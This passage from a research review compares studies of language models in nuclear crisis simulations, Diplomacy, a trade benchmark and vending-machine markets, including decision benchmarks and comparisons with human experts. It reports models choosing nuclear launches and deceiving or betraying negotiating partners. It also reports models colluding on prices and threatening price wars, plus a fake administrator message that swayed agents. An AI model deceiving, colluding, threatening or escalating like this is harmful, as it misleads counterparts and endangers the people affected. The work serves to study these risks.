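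Payne's hypothesis about RLHF is mainly meant to explain restraint. Human raters reward diplomatic answers, so GPT-5.2 may have learned to avoid escalation even when that meant losing the game. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the games with deadlines, so Payne describes the effect of RLHF as a "high threshold" rather than a ban. Payne still sees some restraint above the threshold, since GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets and never chose all-out nuclear war. Panda and Reddie summarise the hypothesis as the claim that RLHF makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse.

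Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, and that differences between the underlying models could also explain GPT-5.2's restraint. The evidence that GPT-5.2 still has a limit against all-out war is weak. Claude and Gemini together chose all-out war once in about 370 moves. A model that chose it at the same rate would have a nearly 50% chance of never choosing it in about 280 moves, the number GPT-5.2 made.

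A threshold can also explain either outcome after the fact, since restraint can be attributed to too little pressure and escalation to enough of it. The idea is testable only if someone specifies in advance how much pressure should lead to escalation.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results if an experimenter changes one feature of the game and keeps the rest the same.

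| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | Train one copy of an open model further on works about coercion, and another on works about settling and ending wars | The copies differ from the first turn, even without a goal |
| Objective | Give Red no goal, a goal of settling with the fewest deaths, or a goal of winning | Only the goal of winning leads to nuclear use |
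| Menu | Offer a list of moves, or let the agents write their own | Free-form games stay calmer even when Red has to win |
| Scoring | Stop paying territory for the higher move | Games start alike and become calmer as the agents see the results |
| RLHF as a threshold | Compare a model with and without this training while the threat of defeat rises in small steps | The RLHF version holds back for longer and then escalates abruptly |

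The scoring test works only if the prompt does not explain the rule, since agents who knew the rule could account for it from the first turn. For the RLHF test, both versions must already be able to follow a game's instructions. GPT-4-Base, which played almost at random in Rivera and colleagues' study, would not qualify.

League and Dawson propose to start by testing the menu and the objective. They would run one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model, varying the kind of move and whether the goals are self-set or given. With 300 runs, each of the four combinations would have 75, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 23 percentage points between two combinations in how often nuclear weapons appear. This seems like the right place to start because the runs would cost little and a large effect of the goal would change the meaning of most earlier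 results. The experiment would not test the effects of training texts or RLHF, which stay the same throughout.

### Attempts to lower escalation

Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce escalation without first settling what causes it. Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' game with eight interacting copies of Mistral-7B, testing two lower temperatures and three prompts, with ten games for each.

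| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short advice about escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The advice was a roughly 50-word summary of a RAND Corporation review. It reminded the agents, for example, that adversaries might misinterpret their actions. The original game already asked each agent to write private thoughts about its situation before acting, and Elbaum and Panter used the reflection prompts to change the subject of those thoughts. These prompts made a large difference, while the general information about escalation made little.

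The most effective prompt is close to an instruction to de-escalate. Its success shows that Mistral-7B responds to a strong hint, but not that the model reasons better about a crisis. Keay's instructions, described in the RUSI article, give a similar hint by requiring the model to weigh escalation against restraint. This may partly explain why those simulated wars seldom escalated out of control.

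Elbaum and Panter also report that violent actions fell by more than 80% under both the lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt. No nuclear strikes occurred with the prompt, but this is weaker evidence because the baseline was only 0.08 per nation per game. That is about six strikes across all ten games, and one or two games could have produced all of them. The prompt also had a smaller effect at the end than on average, with a 41% reduction on the last day. Perhaps a fixed instruction has less influence as the record of hostile moves grows.

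Other tests with several players give mixed results:

- In Adl and Williams' Greenland games, the prompt about an American takeover raised escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6% of choices, and added text about international law brought the share back to 10.9%. The legal text therefore cancelled the effect of another piece of text, and there is no sign that it would lower escalation below the normal level.
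- Public messages made war less common among Chupilkin's agents, though probably not because of what the messages contained.
- Rivera and colleagues told their agents that the crisis was only a simulation. This may have reduced GPT-3.5's most severe actions, but it had no clear effect on GPT-4 or Claude 2.0.

The Japanese prompts lowered nuclear recommendations from models that decided alone, so nobody knows whether they would have the same effect once an opponent replied. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also tests models alone, adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios and shuffling the order of the answers. It cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changes what models decide. A fair test of a calming prompt should therefore include a neutral rewording for comparison. Elbaum and Panter had no such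 control, although the small effect of the RAND summary suggests that extra text alone does not calm the agents much.

A bigger gap is that Elbaum and Panter gave each prompt to all eight nations. A government can add a calming prompt to its own system but not to its rival's, and one-sided restraint can hurt the side that shows it, as it hurt GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game does not measure whether nations achieve their objectives, so it could not have shown such harm. An experimenter could give the prompt to Red alone, as League and Dawson gave Red alone a goal, and record how much Red loses and whether Blue also de-escalates.

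## Bargaining with words: the board game Diplomacy and simulated trade wars

Payne's players could threaten each other but had no way to agree on a settlement. Other researchers have put language models in games where players can propose detailed deals, form alliances and punish a partner who breaks a promise. Models break many promises in these games, though many of the breaches appear to result from confusion rather than betrayal. There is much less evidence about how the other players respond when a promise to them is broken.

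The best-known of these games is Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers of 1901 and compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Each turn begins with private talks, in which players may promise anything. All seven then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Every army and fleet has the same strength, so an attack on a defended region needs support from a second unit, which often belongs to another player. Players therefore need allies, but the rules don't require allies to keep their promises.

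### CICERO and its separate planner

Meta's CICERO was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at a strong human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO's average score in 40 online games in 2022 was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

A planning algorithm, separate from the language model, predicted what each player would do and chose CICERO's moves. Meta had trained the algorithm through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how humans play. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, then wrote messages that fitted the plan.

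Negotiation seems to have added little to CICERO's results. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games among copies of CICERO and varied the messages that some of them could send. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more centres.

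Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with human players, who lied to CICERO more than to each other. They put the rates at 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divided both counts by all the messages humans sent. Divided by the messages sent to each kind of player, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still large gap. The researchers suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they believed it held no grudges. That is plausible, since CICERO did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* reports that agents that punished contract-breakers greatly reduced what a player could gain by breaking a deal.

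### A truce lost to mistrust

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of a deal that would help both sides. CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England. It proposes a truce that would free England to concentrate on Russia and France to concentrate on Italy. The researchers show what CICERO plans after each of three replies from England, with the board unchanged.

| England's reply | CICERO's forecast | CICERO's orders |
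|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the Channel if CICERO's fleet withdraws | England withdraws (85%) | Withdraws the fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because CICERO has fought it all game and might attack again | England attacks (about 90%) | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if CICERO's armies leave Kiel and Holland | Not given | Withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast |

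In the second row, both sides miss a deal that would have left them better off. England refuses because it distrusts CICERO, with some reason. It understands the offer, and its reply shows no sign of bad planning. But the refusal brings on the attack England feared, since CICERO would have withdrawn its fleet if England had agreed. The attack would probably make England feel that it had been right to distrust CICERO.

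Only the reply differs between the rows, so the change in CICERO's orders is a reaction to that reply, an effect that Rivera and colleagues' averages could not isolate. However, the example shows a reaction only to words, in one position, by a planner built for this game. The third row also suggests a way to de-escalate despite mistrust. CICERO withdraws the fleet, which England can see, and keeps enough force at home to survive if England attacks anyway.

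### How often general models broke promises

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, described the board in text so that ordinary language models could play full games without special training. Each tested model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. In eight games per model, one copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and another checked them against France's next orders.

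The table shows the share of promises broken. The overall rates for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are derived from the other figures.

| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51% |

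Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates" and think the models understood which promises would hurt them to keep. But much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order for the right unit. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. Since the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, many of the "betrayals" were probably mistakes or forgotten plans.

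The broken promises in the non-aggression column are the closest to betrayal in the ordinary sense. Kimi K2 broke about half of its non-aggression promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash about a fifth. Kimi K2 also broke a larger share of its promises overall, partly because it promised more joint attacks, but it would still have broken about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises. Smaller differences in the table mean little because each model played eight games and the judges agreed with each other only moderately well.

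Every's *AI Diplomacy* (2025), an account by the project's builder of exhibition games among 18 models, describes similar contrasts. The builder's impression, which is not based on counts, is that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated while Claude models often chose peace over victory.

Newer models kept more of their agreements in a different game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of the board game Risk, in which four players each have a secret pair of regions to conquer and can make private, non-binding deals. A mixed group of six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, kept 70% of their agreements on average, compared with 65% for human players. This gap could easily be due to chance, although the abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable than the models. Only the difference between humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro,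 which kept 78%, is clear.

Judging from its private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro also deceived more than the average agent, sending a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the group. A player can deceive without breaking any agreement, for example by hiding what it is trying to conquer. Counting broken promises misses this kind of deception, just as comparing signals with actions missed some deception in Payne's nuclear tournament.

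### After a betrayal

Duffy and colleagues compared each promise only with the next set of orders, so their counts do not show how players responded to broken promises. O'Neill and colleagues describe one game that shows how a player responded to betrayal. Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow as well. On turn 7 Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, and by turn 14 the alliance was working again and Blue was sending troops to help. On turn 17 Yellow attacked Blue and won.

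From the moves alone, Yellow would have seemed a forgiving player until the last turn. Its apparent forgiveness was a way to gain time and troops, unlike forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

It is hard to know how common such reconciliations are. O'Neill and colleagues measured how far each player's negotiating partners differed from the players it attacked, with higher values meaning more separation. The average agent scored 0.93, humans 0.85 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.84. The average agent therefore seems to separate friends from enemies more firmly than people do, which would make alliances slower to break and to mend.

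Duffy and colleagues tested whether a player could persuade hostile powers to stop considering it an enemy. They set up a position in which all six other powers, each played by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one phase of talks in which to use an assigned method of persuasion, and each method had 20 trials. Success meant that a power stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, but the researchers did not check whether it also stopped attacking. A fake administrator's message ordering the reader to obey succeeded 31% of the time. Among the other methods, lies and sincere apologies worked best, but even lies succeeded only about 11% of the time. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little.

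Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that in human games too, players who apologised more in a given year tended to gain more supply centres (a correlation of 0.18). This is weak evidence that apologising helps, because a player who has just seized a neighbour's territory has more to apologise for.

Duffy and colleagues also found a strong correlation between aggressive messages and bad relations for most models, and Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as the game went on. The models may have been responding to one another's hostility, but army growth could also explain the pattern. Relations usually worsened as a player's army grew, and a growing player may also write more aggressively, whatever its neighbours write back.

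Alliances may have lowered some models' scores. o3 scored clearly higher than Kimi K2 when players couldn't talk, but about the same when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its allies made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, talking reduced aggression but put o3 at a disadvantage, though the scores are noisy and the comparison involves only two models.

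### How much the prompt mattered

With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered 59% of its units to hold (stay in place). Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", and the share fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the last prompt and three with the basic one. The models may have played peacefully under the basic prompt because they did not know that standing still loses at Diplomacy, and apparently not because they had a settled preference for peace.

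O'Neill and colleagues told one player in each game to deceive when necessary. The share of its negotiations that included deceptive messages rose from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 71% to 62%. Its win rate rose from 22% to 33%, barely more than the 31% it reached when prompted to bargain harder instead. The other players did not have these prompts. Each game has only one winner, so if all four players had received them, they could not all have won more often.

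### Binding deals in TradeWar

A trade agreement between governments usually has more force than a promise in Diplomacy. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the program carries out any valid agreement that two countries sign. Six invented countries trade goods such as vehicles and machinery for five simulated years. Once a year, pairs of countries can negotiate for up to 50 rounds over tariffs and the share of its imports that one country will buy from the other. A country can also raise its import barriers without anyone's consent.

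After both sides sign, the program checks that the terms are specific and possible, applies them, and works out how much trade takes place. Two rules make the results hard to predict:

- A larger share for one supplier leaves less for the others. Suppose a country buys 50% of its machinery from A, 30% from B and 20% from C. If it promises B 50%, A falls to about 36% and C to about 14%, although neither took part in the deal.
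- An exporter can promise more than it can make. If it can produce 100 units and two customers of equal priority order 90 and 60, they receive 60 and 40.

Each country's final score runs from 0 to 100. Economic growth and the trade balance count for 20 points each, and unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets for 15 each.

All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the benchmark compares ways of using one old model, not different models. PromptLLM follows a plain prompt to reason step by step. MemoryLLM also remembers earlier talks in the same game. TACTIC, which Kong and colleagues designed, plans its offers, keeps a profile of each rival and learns from the results of past deals. The other two agents use no language model.

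| Agent | Agreement rate | Final score | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| PromptLLM | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| MemoryLLM | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that agreement rates are a poor guide to the value of the deals, but their agents rank in the same order by agreement rate as by deal value. The individual cases support the conclusion better. In one, a manufacturing country that wanted to sell more machinery proposed broad market access, but the buyer would sign only limited, specific terms. A friendly but vague agreement reduced the seller's unmet export target only from 24% to 21%. When the seller instead named a particular share and tariff cut, the shortfall fell to 10%.

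Poor planning caused this missed deal. The buyer had stated what it would sign, so neither mistrust nor a hidden intention prevented the deal, but the seller did not turn goodwill into terms the program could carry out. Kong and colleagues do not report how much the buyer would have gained, though it was willing to sign. They condensed the case from patterns in their logs, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

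### Pressure and retaliation

After one importer rejected its request to sell more vehicles, TACTIC asked for less the next year, proposing a smaller package for machinery, which the importer signed. Across 20 consecutive games against PromptLLM, TACTIC's score rose from 58 to 73, while a version that kept no memory between games reached 65. Kong and colleagues don't report the opponents' scores for these games, so it is unclear whether TACTIC found deals that helped both sides or became better at taking from its rivals.

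TACTIC also lowers its trust in a partner whose goods do not arrive, even if the partner ran out of capacity. This is sensible for planning next year's imports, but using it to judge the partner's good faith repeats the mistake models made in Payne's tournament when they treated accidents as deliberate.

Despite the benchmark's name, Kong and colleagues do not measure whether one country's tariff leads another to raise its own, so we cannot tell whether retaliation continued or subsided. They do test a sudden trade barrier, which cut TACTIC's score by 17% and PromptLLM's by 32%, but the program imposed it, so the agents had no aggressor to punish. Having a scripted country raise its tariff in only some of the games would show whether the agents retaliate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) uses this kind of test for prices, measuring how far a rival's price falls in the period after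 a firm cuts its own.

### A price war caused by misreading

Some of the clearest evidence of economic escalation comes from simulated shops. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers run by language models readily kept their prices high together. The experimenters then paired a language model with a simpler program that learns by trial and error. The model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program could not interpret this as a signal and kept trying different prices. The model mistook these changes for undercutting and cut its own price in response. Repeated cuts brought prices down to a competitive level, which benefited customers.

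Recent models also undercut each other on purpose. In July 2026 the company Andon Labs had three of them run competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). If every customer chose the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents on every drink sold instead of 65 cents on a third of them. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test and won with $11,182. However, TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate solo test and puts Sol first in the competition, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000.

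An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, used threats to keep prices up. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes how it agreed on prices with its competitors, raised its own by about 34%, and frequently warned them that charging less would start a price war. This is deterrence in Schelling's sense, and the threat was fairly credible because Opus 4.8 could point to larger reserves than its rival had.

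## One model deciding alone, and what changes when the opponent can answer

In the simulated shops, prices fell because a language model misread its rival's moves and kept responding to them. Asking that model for a single price would have revealed nothing unusual. Much of the evidence about language models and nuclear weapons comes from single choices like this, in which a model reads about a crisis, picks a move, and never learns what its opponent does next. These tests can put many models in exactly the same situation, which live games rarely do, but they are a poor guide to how a crisis between two models would unfold.

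### Nine fixed rounds and one decision

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource by choosing a level of pressure each round, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). The experimenter scripted the first nine rounds, so the model chooses only Alpha's move in the tenth and last. Alpha has just armed its nuclear weapons and Beta has none, so a launch destroys Beta and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or ethics.

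The history has three versions, in which Alpha is losing (with 10% of the resource to Beta's 55%), tied with Beta at 30% each, or winning (55% to 10%). In March 2026, each model faced each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows the share of runs in which the model launched.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Tied, English | Tied, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
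|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 behaved much like GPT-5.2. Japanese clearly lowered the launch rate only for the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which launched in every English run.

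The paper describes launching as always the optimal move, but when Alpha is winning, level 8 also guarantees victory, because Beta cannot go above 8 and equal levels change nothing. Launching in that position destroys a country without improving the result, which makes GPT-5.2's 100% launch rate the most striking number in the table.

A follow-up test with Claude Sonnet, using the winning history, tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning language. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The paper concludes that the reasoning language drives the effect. But with an English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs. The gap may therefore arise more because the instruction to reason in English increased launches than because reasoning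 in Japanese reduced them.

Because the history is fixed, the experiment also doesn't test how the crisis got that far. Claude Opus launched in 90% of the English runs in which it was losing, but it had not chosen the nine moves that put it there, and might never have armed in round 9. Beta also plays more aggressively in the losing history than in the winning one, so some of the difference between the losing and winning results could be a reaction to Beta's behaviour. However, in the explanation the paper prints, Opus describes launching as the only way left to win.

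### The same question asked five times

On 3 December 2026, Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, announced a much larger test built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* contains 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of every scenario five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The same team had earlier tested seven models on foreign policy more generally in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues,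 2025).

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7, another Chinese model). Almost all of these were threats. No model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of the fixed-history test above, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers here. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were at least 53% in English and 1.9% here. The prompts explain much of the difference, since the fixed-history prompt tells the model to win a game against a defenceless opponent, while this one asks for advice to a real state. Launch rates, like forgiveness rates in the prisoner's dilemma, therefore do not carry over from one test to another.

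The benchmark's most useful result may be how often a model gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the five answers differed on whether to involve nuclear weapons at all. A benchmark can average such answers, but in a live game a single answer goes into the rival's next prompt, so two games that began identically can develop very differently.

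Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference was larger than the effect of sentences that stressed a threat to national survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike, which added at most about 8 percentage points. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models and says they cannot show whether such differences are biases. Some differences may be reasonable, since nuclear states have different doctrines.

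These comparisons change who is deciding and how much pressure they are under, but they do not change the opponent's last move while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed, so they cannot measure how models react to it. The format also rules out some sensible strategies. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, which is useful only if the other side can meet them.

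### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of language models with experts, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions. In the first move, a team set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, it learned that the weapon had accidentally caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to respond to a China that was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo. A team's first move did not affect the situation it faced in the second, and the people and models never played each other.

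GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates not significantly different from the experts'. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this count the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets, so the more capable models were not simply more aggressive. The simulated discussions were oddly harmonious, and describing every team member as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the team did.

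The pacifists and sociopaths in this last finding were on the model's own team, so Payne is wrong to summarise it as an inability to model differences between opponents. Lamparth and colleagues assigned the posture of the opponent, China, at random, and it changed the choices of the human teams and all three models. This is one of the few tests to show a reaction in both people and models, although finding an effect in each group does not establish which reacted more strongly.

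Another measure shows how consistent teams were with themselves across the two moves. Human teams that had been aggressive in the first move were aggressive in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had started with de-escalation. The gap was 29 percentage points for people, 26 for GPT-4, and 13 to 14 for the other two models. These gaps don't measure reaction to China, because China's posture did not depend on what the team had done.

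In a 2026 comparison with newer models and less experienced people, Solopova and colleagues report that six models chose the same action as groups of MBA students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions, but only 16 to 33% of second-round decisions. They conclude that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops.

I doubt the drop shows that, for reasons in the design.

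The students announced and discussed the first round's results before choosing again. The printed prompt asks a model for every country's moves in both rounds at once, so the models got no new information between rounds. The first-round figures also include a wildfire exercise that had no second round and produced the highest agreement. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would match the students 17 to 33% of the time, and second-round agreement was close to that.

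*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an older and much smaller exercise, a Taiwan Strait game played in December 2023. A human team and GPT-4 separately played the US National Security Council. The same people played China against both, responding to their moves turn by turn. The human US team threatened force, escorted ships through a blockade and used offensive cyber operations, while GPT-4 mostly sought talks and tried to limit the confrontation.

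China backed down against the human team, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for invading Taiwan. GPT-4 would still have looked like the safer player on a single-decision test. China's behavior fits Jervis's deterrence model, in which restraint invites an aggressor to go further. The human team had signaled a tougher response than it planned, having privately decided not to use force to defend those islands.

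However, one game is very little evidence. Americans played the role of China, knew which opponent was the machine, and were not fully separated from the human team's discussions.

### From one decision to a whole crisis

Suppose a model escalates from a calm situation 10% of the time in a single-decision test. Two such agents facing each other for 12 turns make 24 decisions in total. If those decisions are independent, the chance that both agents stay calm throughout is 0.9<sup>24</sup>, or about 8%, so at least one escalates in about 92% of games.

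The independence assumption matters a great deal here. Suppose half of all scenarios never provoke the model and the other half provoke it 20% of the time. The average is still 10%, the same as if every scenario provoked the model equally often. But at least one agent now escalates in only about 50% of games, because nearly every game in the provocative half has an escalation and no game in the other half does.

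Reacting to a rival's escalation cannot change the 92%, because there is no escalation to react to until one agent escalates, though growing trust during a long calm could lower it. Reaction changes how the crisis continues after that. Suppose an escalated agent steps down with probability 0.2 each turn. If both agents have escalated and neither reacts to the other, it takes about 8.5 turns on average until both are calm again. It would take 25 turns if they had to step down together, which happens in only 4% of turns, but one can step down before the other.

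We can compare three pairs of agents. In the first, neither agent reacts to the other. In the second, a calm agent whose rival has escalated escalates 80% of the time, instead of 10%. In the third, an escalated agent whose rival is calm steps down 80% of the time, instead of 20%. The pairs are otherwise the same. A crisis lasts as long as at least one agent is escalated.

| Pair | Escalation within 12 turns | Average length of a crisis | Share of turns with both calm, in the long run |
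|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 92% | 6.6 turns | 44% |
| Retaliates against escalation | 92% | 25 turns | 17% |
| Relents when the rival is calm | 92% | 1.6 turns | 77% |

A test that starts from calm or from mutual escalation would not distinguish the three pairs, which differ only when one side has escalated and the other has not. A single-decision test can detect this difference only if it includes such one-sided histories. Pal and colleagues included them by asking models for a move after each of the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma.

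### One model against three kinds of opponent

Even a complete set of such histories leaves out parts of a live game, where the agents' own choices determine which situations they meet. Each agent can also learn from a long record of the other's behaviour, as Claude did when it came to expect another conventional move from GPT-5.2 just before a nuclear strike. The same model may also behave differently with different rivals, as Gemini did in Payne's first-strike games.

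To separate these effects, an experimenter could give one model the same crisis, role and prompt in every game, conceal who it is playing, and change only the opponent. The first opponent would follow one of two scripts, which are identical until turn 4, when one escalates and the other stays calm. Any difference beyond chance in the model's later moves would be a reaction to the opponent's behavior. The second opponent would be a copy of the model, so both sides could react in the same way. The third would be a different model that has already faced the same scripts.

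If one model retaliates 80% of the time in the scripted games and the other 10%, a calculation like the one above gives the expected length of a live crisis between them. If live games last much longer than that, the agents must be responding to more than each other's last move, and reputation would be an obvious possible cause. A useful extra control would be to replay a live opponent's recorded moves to a fresh copy of the model, so that it faces realistic behaviour it cannot influence. With 100 games per condition, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in how often crises turn nuclear.

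None of the crisis experiments described so far tests one model against all three kinds of opponent (a script, a copy of itself and a different model). Payne used copies and different models but no script, while Chupilkin apparently used only copies. Akata and colleagues came closest. They tested GPT-4 against all three, but only in games with two moves, which are too few for a spiral of escalation.

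CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, faced a nuclear rival whose moves the designers had secretly scripted. The rival escalated every round, from a territorial dispute to strikes on the players' early-warning radars. All the players faced the same script, so the games could not measure how much they reacted to it. Repeating the games with a second, calmer script would measure this, and giving both scripts to language models would allow the comparison with humans that most of these studies lack.

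### When models advise people

No government is known to let a language model run a nuclear crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that military AI consists mainly of decision-support systems. By early 2026, US military planners were using Claude daily alongside Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing military data, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that American plans for joint command also use AI at the stage where officers interpret incoming information, and include linking nuclear command to the same system.

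Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because they see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Its players bring professional habits and tolerances for risk that they may never have put into words, and the discussion afterwards helps reveal why they acted as they did. If language models replace those players, the game produces data about the models instead of about human judgement. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's options, and analyse notes after the game.

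Payne largely accepts the point about data. The case for the simulations is that governments need to know how models reason before relying on them more. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Computer Weekly quotes Payne calling such research "essential preparation for a world in which AI increasingly shapes strategic outcomes".

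Panda and Reddie are right that a nuclear strike in Payne's tournament does not show what a president would do. But if both presidents' staffs consult models, the models' tendencies can affect how a human crisis unfolds. The size of that effect depends on how often people follow the advice.

Human review may help less than one would expect. Suppose the two agents that escalate from calm 10% of the time now only advise officials. If the officials accept half of the recommendations to escalate, and never escalate on their own, the chance of an escalation within 12 turns falls from 92% to 71%. If they accept one in ten, it falls to 21%. These figures assume that officials reject advice at random. Review would work better if they were more likely to reject the most dangerous advice, and worse if they trusted the agents most when frightened.

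Messmer recalls a case in which a person caught a machine's mistake. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that five American missiles were on their way. He doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new, so he decided that it was a false alarm. In 2003, however, the US Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were involved. Two cases cannot show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, but Petrov had specific reasons to doubt the warning, and a fluent argument from a language model might not give its reader any.

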